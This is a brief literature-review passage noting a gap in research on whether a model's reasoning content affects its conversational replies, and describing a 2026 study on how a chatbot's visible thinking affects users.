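No published study appears to have tested whether the content of the reasoning affects replies in conversation. The closest one with human participants is *Watching AI Think* (2026), in which people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot. The study varied whether the visible thinking emphasized emotional support or expertise, but used the same prompting to generate the chatbot's suggestions. It therefore concerns how visible thinking affects the user, not how a reasoning block affects the reply.
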